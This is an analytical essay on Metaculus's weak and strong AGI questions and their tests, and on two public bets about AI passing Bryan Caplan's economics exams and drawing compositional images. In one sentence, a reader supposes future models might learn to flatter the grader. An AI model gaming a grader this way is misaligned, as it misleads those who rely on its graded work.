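The original text of Metaculus's *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* acknowledges that AGI is hard to define. It aims for a definition based on established benchmarks, and concedes that this sets "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question, which asks about an adversarial test of whether machines have matched people. The last column of the table is an inference, since the text doesn't explain why these tests were chosen.

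| Test | What the system must do | What it probably stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Open-ended conversation |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set, such as WinoGrande | Common sense |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on a full maths section from about 2015–2020, working only from images of the pages | Mathematical reasoning and reading |
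| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn the Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Learning from experience |

The text describes all of this as easy for a typical college-educated person. That is doubtful for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, because the threshold is the 75th percentile, which about three-quarters of test takers don't reach. In 2016 that was a score of 600 out of 800.

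The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain how it solved an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress while playing the game. The writers said this requirement was meant to rule out a set of specialised programs joined together for the tests, not to add introspection as a fifth test.

The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system could pass, so a company doesn't have to run the tests. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes years later.

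Metaculus has changed this text at least twice. By March 2023, the date of a copy under the name of Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the title and definition referred to "weakly general AI" instead of AGI, but the four tests were the same word for word. Metaculus most likely made the change because of the strong question, which opened seven months after the weak one and whose web address still contains the words "date of artificial general intelligence". Only one of the two questions could sensibly keep the name. The new title did not affect which systems would pass, but anyone who had forecast "AGI" in early 2020 now had a forecast about something that sounded much less impressive.

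The other amendment changed the test itself. The 2023 copy still required the system to have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, a limit Metaculus later dropped. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text that include many old exams, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. Under the old wording, probably nobody could have shown that a modern model qualified. Without the limit, the test is practical to run, but a model may have seen the questions before.

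### Three out of four

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about AI, claimed that AI had met three of the four criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported that he repeated the claim in March and pointed out that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT.

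Both articles warn that nobody has independently confirmed all of this, and both misstate the criteria. They give the SAT requirement as 75%, when it is the 75th percentile. The March article also suggests that the remaining game might be *Breakout* or *Space Invaders*, which AI systems mastered in 2015, so a reader who relied on it would think the last test was already easy.

Mollick is wrong to credit GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, because its reported scores were below the required 90%. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that people interpret through common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported a best score of 77.7% on WinoGrande, the large, harder set that Metaculus gives as its example. On the original set, which is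 much smaller and easier, GPT-3 scored between 88.3% and 89.7%, and OpenAI cautioned that some of those sentences had appeared in its training data.

GPT-4 also fell short, scoring 87.5% on WinoGrande in OpenAI's 2023 report. A Google model called ST-MoE had scored about 96% the year before, after training on WinoGrande's own practice problems, but it was a research model that couldn't have attempted the game. Today's leading models would very likely exceed 90%, but the evidence is mostly indirect because developers have largely switched to harder tests.

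The SAT claim is stronger. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the maths section, around the 89th percentile and well above the requirement. But in the result that Mollick cites, OpenAI gave the model the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them, while Metaculus requires the system to work from images of the pages alone. This difference is now a minor obstacle, because later models routinely read photographed pages.

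Metaculus had a separate question on this skill, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, with a deadline of 2025. In December 2024, the question was closed to new forecasts at 70% but still unresolved, although OpenAI had published GPT-4's score, one of the clearest results in the field, 21 months earlier. The administrators may not have got round to resolving it.

### The Loebner Prize

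Hugh Loebner funded the annual contest, which began in 1991. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first one, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers thought no program had any chance in an unrestricted test, so they limited each conversation to a single topic and required the judges to avoid "trickery or guile". The judges were members of the public with no special knowledge of computing. Technical problems and press deadlines cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to seven.

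Joseph Weintraub's program won with the topic "whimsical conversation", which meant that its nonsensical replies could pass as whimsy. Five of the ten judges labelled it human. Three judges labelled a real woman a computer after she discussed Shakespeare, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about him. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for exploiting the rules so well, but concluded that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful result.

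In later years the contest gave a bronze medal to the most humanlike program and reserved silver for one that could fool half the judges. Weintraub's program had fooled half the judges in 1991, so the difficulty of a "silver" test depends heavily on which version of the contest it is supposed to resemble. The 2018 finals were much tougher, with each of the four judges questioning every program alongside a person for 25 minutes. The bronze medal winner, a chatbot called Mitsuku, fell far short of silver. Its creator, Steve Worswick, complained that a program had to withhold information, since a person who gave the exact population of Norway would not seem very human.

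Even this format involves a lot of luck. A perfect mimic would fool each judge half the time, so it would fool at least two out of four with a probability of 11/16, or 69%. A program with a one-in-four chance of fooling each judge would fool at least two 26% of the time. Metaculus requires a system to pass "reliably", which presumably excludes a single lucky contest, but doesn't specify how many contests would be enough.

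The last Loebner Prize contest, in 2019, had no judges. The prize was therefore defunct almost from the day the weak question opened in January 2020. That question can still be resolved because the words "of the type" allow a similar test run by someone else. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the prize itself, although it opened two years after the last contest. Its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous in March 2025.

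The Metaculus administrators had no organiser to consult, so they had to decide what "silver" meant. They saw in old transcripts that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schemas, and concluded that the test must be adversarial and the judges "reasonably well informed". That reading is sensible for the later contests but hardly fits the first.

On this reading, GPT-4.5 has not passed. Its 73% in Jones and Bergen's experiment came from untrained judges in five-minute tests. If it did equally well with each Loebner judge, it would win silver about 94% of the time, but nobody has shown that it could fool informed judges for 25 minutes. Mollick is right if passing any respectable Turing test is enough, but the question's administrators interpret it more strictly.

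Forecasters seem to have found this hard to predict. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters and stood at 60%, with the middle half of forecasts between 40% and 75%. In December 2024 it too had closed but had not yet been resolved.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The player in this 1984 game guides an explorer through an underground pyramid full of locked doors, skulls and fatal drops. The first level has 24 rooms. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The game is notoriously difficult for this method because the first points come only after a long series of well-timed moves. A program that presses buttons at random almost never earns points, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from.

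The weak AGI question links to an older one about Montezuma's Revenge. In Metaculus's *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), 90 forecasters gave a median date of June 2019. OpenAI built a strong player before then. The system used an internal reward for finding unfamiliar scenes, and its best version found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally all of them, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans*. But it needed thousands of hours of simulated play, and Metaculus allows fewer than 100 hours.

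A more efficient method, Go-Explore, keeps a record of the places it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. *TopoExplore* (2026) compared it with a version that also favours unvisited rooms whose neighbours it has already visited. The new version found rooms faster at first, but its lead had faded by two million frames. Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs and the new version in 60%. The successful Go-Explore runs took a median of 42 million frames.

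The Atari console shows 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. If *TopoExplore* counts every frame, 42 million is about 194 hours, nearly twice the limit, though some runs may have been much faster than the median. Another difficulty is that the best-known form of Go-Explore returns to earlier places by restoring a saved state of the game, which someone with only the standard controls can't do.

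General models have had the opposite problem. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on seven difficult Atari games without training it on them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where jumps must be timed to a fraction of a second, it recognised that it should fetch the key but couldn't control the character well enough to reach it. It scored zero, compared with 4,753 for a human player.

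In September 2026 an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship and a much newer model than GPT-4o, play the three-dimensional puzzle game *Portal* from start to finish. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls and cost $571 at list prices. The game was paused while the model was thinking. The full recording lasts about 24 hours, or about two with the pauses removed.

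This makes it much more plausible that a general model could explore Montezuma's pyramid. But the run would not pass the weak question even if the game were the right one, because Astra received the character's position as well as screenshots and a modified tool carried out its moves. Metaculus allows only visual input and standard controls. CozyBlaze also said that people shouldn't treat the run as a benchmark. It is less clear whether the pauses matter. The limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests counting only the time when the game is running, but an adjudicator could reasonably disagree.

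An adjudicator would also have to decide what "learn" means. Maps and walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge* have been online for decades, so a language model's training data might already include the location of every key. A program like Go-Explore starts without them and has to discover the rooms by playing. The test was probably meant to measure that kind of discovery, but its text doesn't forbid prior knowledge.

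No developer appears to have published an attempt at all 24 rooms by a general model. This may be because the models still fail, or because a 1984 game offers developers little that newer tests don't. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a hobbyist writes that he became interested in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, partly because of the weak question. He considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and held open only by this game. He also mistakenly lists among its criteria a two-hour Turing test that belongs to the strong question.

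### Whether one system has done it all

Mollick's three passes came from three models, so even if all three were correct, they wouldn't show that a single system had passed three tests. This is partly a technicality, since a newer model can generally do what its predecessors did. But the unified-system clause matters for the game, because without it a developer could connect a chatbot to Go-Explore and claim the combination as weakly general AI.

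Cases in between are harder to judge. A language model could write a game-playing program, train it for 90 hours and use it to explore the pyramid, while reporting on its progress and explaining every decision about the training. The clause excludes a system that is "simply" cobbled together from parts, but the general model would have made the specialised part itself, as a person might build a tool. The author and his two experts would have to decide whether that is cheating or a particularly good demonstration of generality.

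A single network isn't necessarily general either. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, which could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was unified in the literal sense that one set of weights did everything, but DeepMind had trained it on 604 separate tasks, and it gave little sign of being able to learn very different ones.

Some traders have based their decisions on these details. The creator of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened the market when the median on Metaculus's weak question was 18 October 2025. One trader bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system clause. Another refused to trade because the market required industry experts to agree that weak AGI had arrived, and he considered them biased. The market's 29% probability implied a later date than the Metaculus median on which it was based.

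### The strong question

The strong question has the same structure but harder tests. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which reproduces the criteria, all the tests are "completable by at least some humans", which is a much higher standard than being completable by a typical college graduate.

| Test | Requirement | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio | No published test in this form |
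| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent, from written instructions | No public demonstration |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, and at least 75% in every subject | Leading models exceed the average; the minimum for each subject is harder |
| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a test called APPS at the first attempt | Developers rarely report it any more |

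The exam questions come from MMLU, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled from 57 subjects. The best models have averaged above 90% on it since about 2024, so it no longer separates them. The minimum of 75% in every subject may be harder to reach than a high average. Some of the answer keys contain errors, especially in virology, so a model could fall below the minimum by giving correct answers.

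In APPS, a solution counts only if it passes every test for that problem, and the question allows only one attempt per problem. Current models can write much harder software than this, so most of them would probably do well. But no leading developer appears to have published a qualifying score, and those who could produce one are focused on newer benchmarks.

Assembling the Ferrari is the requirement furthest from what language models do. The AI has to control a robot that can handle small parts, follow instructions and notice when a piece doesn't fit. The test is meant to be about the AI, so the robot is assumed to have suitable hands ("appropriate actuators"), but someone still has to build or buy the hardware. One demonstration is enough, and assembling something of similar difficulty would also count.

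Judges in the Turing test are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour people and to unmask the machine. The text specifies this in advance, whereas the administrators had to infer it for the Loebner Prize. A single demonstration is again enough, as long as the administrators think the test is well designed. The text doesn't give a pass mark, so they have considerable discretion.

The strong question can resolve in three ways, and the first to occur settles it. A system can demonstrate all four abilities, its developers can state confidently and credibly that it has them, or the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. On the weak question, the author and experts vote only if there is a dispute. On the strong question, they can apparently vote without one, so it might resolve before any system has assembled the model Ferrari.

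### The arithmetic of passing every test

A composite criterion is harder to meet than any of its parts. Suppose that by some date a system has a 90% chance of having passed each of three tests and a 30% chance of having passed a fourth. If the results are independent, the chance that it will have passed all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 22%. These figures are illustrative, but the weak question is roughly like this, with *Montezuma's Revenge* as the fourth test.

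The tests probably aren't independent, because a more capable model will tend to do better on all of them. This raises the chance of passing them all only slightly, since that chance can't exceed the 30% chance of passing the hardest test. It could be much lower if the tests conflict, and they do somewhat, because training a model to be honest about what it is may make it worse at the Turing test.

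If the models improve at everything except the game, raising the first three chances from 90% to 99%, the combined chance rises only from 22% to 29%. If the first three had stayed at 90% and the chance for the game had doubled to 60%, the combined chance would have doubled too, to 44%. Several years of progress in language and mathematics could therefore change the forecast much less than a weekend of work on the Atari game by one person.

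As with the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, someone also has to run the tests, although here a developer can vouch for the result instead. If there is a 70% chance that either happens, the original 22% falls to 15%. For the weak question, whether either happens may now matter more than any doubt about the technology.

### Why the dates moved

Archived copies show how the forecast changed. The dates on the archive files are unreliable, but the copies can be ordered by the number of forecasters, which only goes up. At the first point in the table, Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had 1,516 forecasters.

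| Copy of the weak question | Median date |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, 1,516 forecasters | 12 November 2027 |
| Metaculus, 1,523 forecasters | 21 October 2027 |
| Metaculus, 1,581 forecasters | 14 October 2026 |
| Metaculus, 1,663 forecasters | 2 May 2027 |
| Metaculus, 1,674 forecasters (August 2025) | 19 April 2027 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters (July 2026) | 23 August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters (late October 2026) | 3 September 2027 |

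Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved 16 months later, while AI systems improved quickly. Someone who read only the question's title might have concluded that forecasters had become disillusioned with AI.

Much of the shift could come from the passage of time alone. If forecasters believe there is the same small chance every month that someone will complete the tests, the median always stays the same distance ahead, so each month without success moves it a month later. The median was about 20 months away in August 2025 and about 25 months away eleven months later. On this simple model, the passage of time accounts for 11 of the 16 months, and the other five reflect forecasters becoming only slightly more pessimistic about the wait.

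But progress should have shortened the wait by making a pass more likely each month. The arithmetic above suggests why it didn't. The models improved mostly in abilities that forecasters already expected them to have, and another year without a serious attempt at the game gave forecasters a reason to doubt that anyone would make one.

For a rough comparison, the strong question's median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 29 November 2031 with 1,421 forecasters, 4 April 2030 with 1,499, and July 2032 with 1,741. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, recorded September 2032 in March 2026, and by July the median was October 2032, only three months later than it was with 1,741 forecasters. A general loss of confidence in AI would probably have delayed both questions' medians by more similar amounts, so the weak question's larger shift is more likely to come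 from its own tests.

By late October 2026, both medians were earlier than in July, the weak question's by almost a year and the strong question's by nearly two. A change in both at once looks more like a response to new AI systems. Astra came out in September, and its run through *Portal* was the sort of evidence that someone who doubted the Atari test would have wanted, but the timing doesn't prove that forecasters were reacting to it.

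In the October forecast, a quarter of the probability on the weak question was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this may come from people who hadn't updated their forecasts. But forecasting a past date is also reasonable, because the question resolves to the date when the winning system first became public. If someone showed in 2028 that a model from early 2026 could pass every test, the question would resolve to early 2026.

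### Passing without being general

The usual objection to both questions is that a developer could train a system for these particular tests. A company could train a language model extensively on *Montezuma's Revenge*, on imitating a human convincingly and on thousands of old SAT problems. The model might meet every criterion of the weak question and still be unable to learn a new game or an unfamiliar job. The unified-system clause wouldn't prevent this false positive, because a developer can train one model for all four tests.

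Some traders expect this even of the strong question. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that satisfies the Metaculus question AGI. He worries that a rigid model that can't develop really new abilities could qualify. The market stood at 76% in favour of "too weak", but only seven people had traded on it and the answer depends on one man's opinion, so the percentage is weak evidence of what forecasters in general think.

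Defenders reply that the tests are deliberately varied. Preparing a model for one does little to help it with the others, and it would be surprising if a model could hold a two-hour conversation under hostile questioning, write software and assemble a car while having almost no general ability. They also argue that a forecasting platform is supposed to use strict criteria. By their reasoning, anyone who thinks weakly general AI is close but will be bad at Atari games should forecast a later date, because the question resolves according to its criteria rather than the phrase in its title.

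The second reply is fair to forecasters, who can read the text, but less fair to people who see only the headline and the date. The first reply is more convincing for the strong question than for the weak one. A general model could now easily pass three of the weak question's tests, so a developer who wanted to claim the milestone would need to prepare for only one game. A game that the adjudicators chose after the developer had finished training would be a better test of generality.

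No one is publicly known to have trained a model for the weak question's tests. The more immediate risk is a false negative, in which the question stays open only because no one has demonstrated a system passing the Atari test. How serious that is depends on whether the game still measures something important. A model that fails because it can't learn from its own mistakes over 100 hours has a real gap in its abilities. The gap is narrower if the model fails because it takes several seconds to choose each move, and it may have little bearing on the model's usefulness elsewhere.

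Errors of either kind would spread to other forecasts. In October 2026 Metaculus also had a question about how many months would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and its median was 28.1. Adding that to the weak question's median of September 2027 gives January 2030. The strong question, which requires an AI that can assemble a model Ferrari, had a median of November 2030. Medians from different groups of forecasters don't add up exactly, but taken at face value, these put superintelligence ten months before an AI that meets the strong question's criteria.

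## Two bets on narrow skills: economics exams and image prompts

Metaculus's composite questions have stayed open partly because nobody has run every test. A bet on one narrow skill is much easier to settle. Two bets from 2022 and 2023, one on image generators and one on economics exams, needed only a few prompts and someone to judge the results, so people tested new models almost as soon as they came out.

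### A D in January, an A in March

Around the end of 2022, the economist Alex Tabarrok told Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, that AI could already do better than most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT the autumn midterm from his labour economics course, expecting it to get a C-minus, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans without much comprehension. It scored 31 out of 100, Caplan reports in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. On that exam, 25 to 34 was a D and 60 or more was an A.

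Caplan concluded that enthusiasts were showing off only AI's best output. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on adversarial Turing tests, thought a D was remarkable. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier, a program usually couldn't even produce a coherent answer to an economics question. He offered a bet, and Caplan, who had won 24 bets in a row, accepted.

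Caplan's *AI Bet!* commits him to giving an AI of Barnett's choice his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan grades it as if it were one of his students. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A-minus on at least five of the six.

The stake is $500, which Barnett paid in advance. If Caplan loses, he "owes Matthew $500", but the terms don't specify whether this is on top of returning the prepayment. It presumably is, because otherwise Barnett could at best get his own money back. If death or incapacity prevents either man from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

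OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Caplan's readers gave it the same midterm. This time Caplan scored its answers at 73, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

Caplan first thought that the model had trained on his January post, which contained the questions and his suggested answers. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but he checked by giving it a midterm from a course he had never taught. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that the model scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

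The bet covers six exams, so results from two don't settle it. In March 2023 Caplan refused to concede because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and because inflation was shrinking the real value of what he might have to pay. His estimate is about right if the AI has a 90% chance of getting an A on each exam. If p is the chance of an A on each exam and the exams are independent, the chance of at least five As is 6p⁵(1−p) + p⁶. That is 89% if p is 0.9, which leaves Caplan an 11% chance of winning, but only 66% if p is 0.8. Barnett wasn't sure in March that GPT-4 was good enough either. Models have improved so much since then that Caplan would very likely lose if he ran the six exams now, but the deadline is still more than two years away.

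### The sceptic as examiner

Caplan writes the exams, knows which answers come from a machine, and keeps Barnett's $500 if he gives low enough grades. He acknowledged in January that readers might suspect him of bias. He could have removed most of the suspicion by having someone mix the machine's paper with his students' papers before he graded, but the terms don't require this.

Caplan doesn't seem to have graded harshly. Barnett ran the 2022 midterm through GPT-4 again and graded it himself, trying to imitate Caplan's nitpicking. He gave it 66, seven points less than Caplan did. The biggest difference was on the two long questions, where Barnett awarded 17 points out of 40 and Caplan 32. GPT-4's answers differed between the two runs, so this isn't a clean comparison of graders, but it gives no sign that Caplan marked GPT-4 down to protect his money. Caplan also published every answer with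 his reasons for the score. An A from him is more convincing than one from an enthusiast, for much the same reason that Kurzweil's rejection of the Goostman result was convincing.

If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or to another economist they both accept. Tabarrok is unlikely to share Caplan's bias, since his high opinion of AI prompted the first test. He can't change a grade, but he can replace the exam with the next most recent midterm. If he excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his $500 back. So if an examiner graded every exam unfairly and Tabarrok caught it each time, the bet would end in a draw.

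The grading scale is a better safeguard. Caplan had already written the answer key and set the curve for his students when he first tested ChatGPT, so he couldn't raise the standard after seeing what a machine could do. But because the scale is relative to the class, an A can include serious mistakes. GPT-4 got its A despite answering that wages need not rise if the government licenses car mechanics without improving their work. Caplan called this a failure to apply basic supply and demand and gave the answer 3 out of 10. GPT-4 got full marks for explaining what two economists on the reading list had argued. The bet also doesn't fix the scale for future exams, so if students get better with the help of AI, the AI will need a higher score for its A.

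Using recent exams only partly protects against memorisation. Caplan put both 2023 tests online with model answers, and if he keeps doing so, an AI in 2029 may have trained on some of the six midterms. Each excluded exam slightly raises that risk, because an older exam replaces it.

Some readers of the April post complained instead that Caplan's exam rewards people who agree with him. One question asked whether an effective altruist, someone who tries to give money where it does the most good, should fund an experiment on universal basic income. GPT-4 answered that a good experiment could produce valuable data. Caplan took off five of the 15 points, partly because the answer missed what he considers the real purpose of such an experiment, to convince believers that the policy is misguided. One reader wondered whether future models would learn to predict how to flatter the grader.

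The same month, the economist Steven Landsburg gave ChatGPT an exam of his own, and its poor performance surprised him (*ChatGPT fails economics*, The Big Questions, 2023). A reader then submitted the exam to GPT-4, which scored 4 out of 90, as Landsburg reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. All the questions came from recent finals in his second-year course at the University of Rochester. If Caplan and Barnett had bet on "an undergraduate economics exam", each could have pointed to a real result from April 2023, one of 4% and the other of 82%. They avoided this by specifying that only Caplan's exams count, but performance on those exams may not be a good guide to how well an AI does economics.

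### Five pictures

The image bet began with *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, in which Scott Alexander tried to get designs from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time. It could draw a woman, a raven and a key, but it often mixed up how they should fit together. It lacked compositionality, the ability to understand or construct a whole from its parts and the relations between them.

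Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these mistakes. Vitor, a pseudonymous commenter, replied that the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world. He thought that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence.

They agreed in June 2022 to test the best available image generator on 1 June 2025, and Alexander would decide which one was best. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reproduces the terms. The generator would draw ten images for each of five prompts. A prompt would count as a success if at least one of its ten images was correct "in every particular", and Alexander needed three successes to win $100. If the two men disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, would judge.

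| Prompt | Wording that caused trouble |
|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its mouth | "shoulder", "key" |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory, looking at a cat wearing a top hat | "factory", "looking at", and who wears the hat |
| Digital art: a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail | "on its tail" |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick | "holding", "lipstick" |
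| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball | "farmer", "cathedral", "holding", "red" |

### Victory after three months

Google had announced two image models, Imagen and PARTI, but hadn't released them. Alexander persuaded someone at the company to run his prompts, and in September 2022 he published the results in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. PARTI succeeded on two prompts and got a third right in the 11th image, one past the limit. He claimed that Imagen had succeeded on three: the cat, the llama and the farmer.

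Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had asked for robots, which the bet's original terms didn't mention. He admitted that a little hat made the robot only "sort of" a farmer, but gave it the benefit of the doubt because using robots had made the prompt harder. In the same post, he denied DALL-E 2 credit because it drew a farmer in front of a cathedral instead of inside it. He could defend each decision, but he judged Imagen, which would win him the bet, more leniently than DALL-E 2, which had failed.

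Many readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling and AI evaluation company Surge AI, then had ten of its workers rate Imagen's pictures. Surge AI reported that the cat was the only picture most of them accepted. They split evenly on the llama, because some thought the bell was a globe or wasn't attached to the tail. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer or was in a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

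Chen also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. This is a harder test, because someone who has read "lipstick" may see lipstick in a smudge. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, a bell on the llama's tail or a cathedral. Even the successful cat picture looked doubtful, since guessers placed the cat on a stage and nobody mentioned a factory.

Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. The terms gave Surge no role, but he and the people who followed the bet came to treat Surge as the judge. Surge did the scoring for a question in his 2023 forecasting contest, which asked whether any AI would win the bet by the end of that year. Prediction market users had put the chance at 62%, and some were furious when OpenAI's DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short.

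That decision depended partly on two pictures of the astronaut and the fox, which Surge AI showed to people who write image prompts professionally. In one picture, they saw a fox with red lipstick, but it was floating next to the astronaut instead of being held. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but what might have been lipstick looked to them like a tongue or a cherry. Neither picture met the bet's requirement that a single image get everything right.

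By late 2024, Google had a newer model, Imagen 3. The post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four successes using only four images per prompt, but warned that Chen might not find the basketball red enough. Alexander later counted three successes in a similar set of pictures, which would have been enough to win. He tried to get a ruling from Chen, heard nothing, and let the bet run until its deadline.

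| Test | Model | Who scored it | Successes out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | A reader | 4 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 |

On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right, and Gwern, whom the original terms named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern still had to decide whether the ball counted as red, and he was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

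### Ten attempts at each prompt

Suppose a model draws each of the five prompts correctly 10% of the time, and that the images are independent. The chance that at least one of ten images for a prompt is right is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The model would succeed on at least three prompts, and win the bet, about 77% of the time. With only one image per prompt, it would win less than 1% of the time. To have an even chance of winning with ten images per prompt, a model needs to be right only about once in 15 images.

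Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, complained that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question. Vitor also came to think that counting only the best image made the task too easy, though he didn't try to back out. Alexander had chosen ten because DALL-E 2 produced ten images per request. Allowing ten images is reasonable for testing whether the tool is useful, because someone who wants an illustration can throw away nine bad ones, but it is much less reasonable for testing whether the model understands the sentence.

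Trying several models has a similar effect. Alexander reported scores for four in September 2022. If each had a 30% chance of reaching three successes by luck, at least one would do so 76% of the time. Marcus objected to this too, and recommended Winoground, a 1,600-item test in which a system must match pictures to captions with the same words in a different order. People scored about 90% on it, while none of the models that Winoground's developers tried did much better than chance. But matching captions isn't the same task as drawing a picture, and Google hadn't taken up an offer of help to run Imagen on the test. In 2022 an outsider could check the bet only if somebody at Google was willing to run the prompts.

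Images made from the same prompt aren't independent, because a model that gets a prompt wrong tends to get it wrong every time. In Surge's 2024 figures, for example, DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two, but it failed in all 30 images for the other three prompts. If each of those images had an independent 10% chance of being correct, all 30 would fail only about 4% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

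Luck doesn't plausibly explain GPT-4o's result either. According to Alexander, it produced all five pictures on the first try, which a model with a 10% success rate would do once in 100,000 tests. If Surge had accepted Imagen's three successes in 2022, the ten attempts would have been a serious reason to doubt them, but the number of attempts no longer mattered by 2025.

Caplan and Barnett allowed only one attempt per exam, and their separate runs suggest how much this limit can matter. One question was about whether a selfish person would be more eager to stay in education if credit markets worked badly. GPT-4 answered "false" in Caplan's run, which earned 4 points out of 10, and "true" in Barnett's, which was correct and earned all 10. If Barnett could have submitted the best of ten answers to every question, the exam would have been a poor measure of how reliably the model reasons.

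### What the results say about understanding

Caplan had originally argued that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and he saw no reason to think AI was different. He had cited the D as evidence for this view, so he could hardly ignore the A. After the April exam he declared GPT-4 "the real deal", an exception to a general rule that he still held. The exams largely ended his disagreement with Barnett, years before the bet was due. It is less clear whether they should have. A commenter on the original terms had pointed out that passing exams has no obvious economic value, except perhaps to students who want to cheat, and would have preferred a bet on writing advertisements or film scripts.

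The dispute about images was harder to settle because it was about what a correct picture proves. *My Bet*, which Alexander wrote when he made the bet, describes a recurring pattern. A critic, usually Marcus, lists simple tasks that a new model fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A larger model then does most of them, and the critic finds others. Alexander added that this doesn't prove the critic wrong, because somebody could fix a particular stupid mistake in ELIZA without giving it anything like human intelligence.

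In 2025 Alexander was less cautious, and said the bet was about whether AI would "master" compositionality. He took the result as support for his view that real understanding is only pattern-matching at a deeper level. Marcus's *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* accepts that Alexander won but denies that GPT-4o has mastered anything. The five prompts had been public for three years, and developers could have trained on them or on similar examples. Marcus also needed only a few minutes to find new prompts that GPT-4o failed. One asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and GPT-4o got it wrong all four times.

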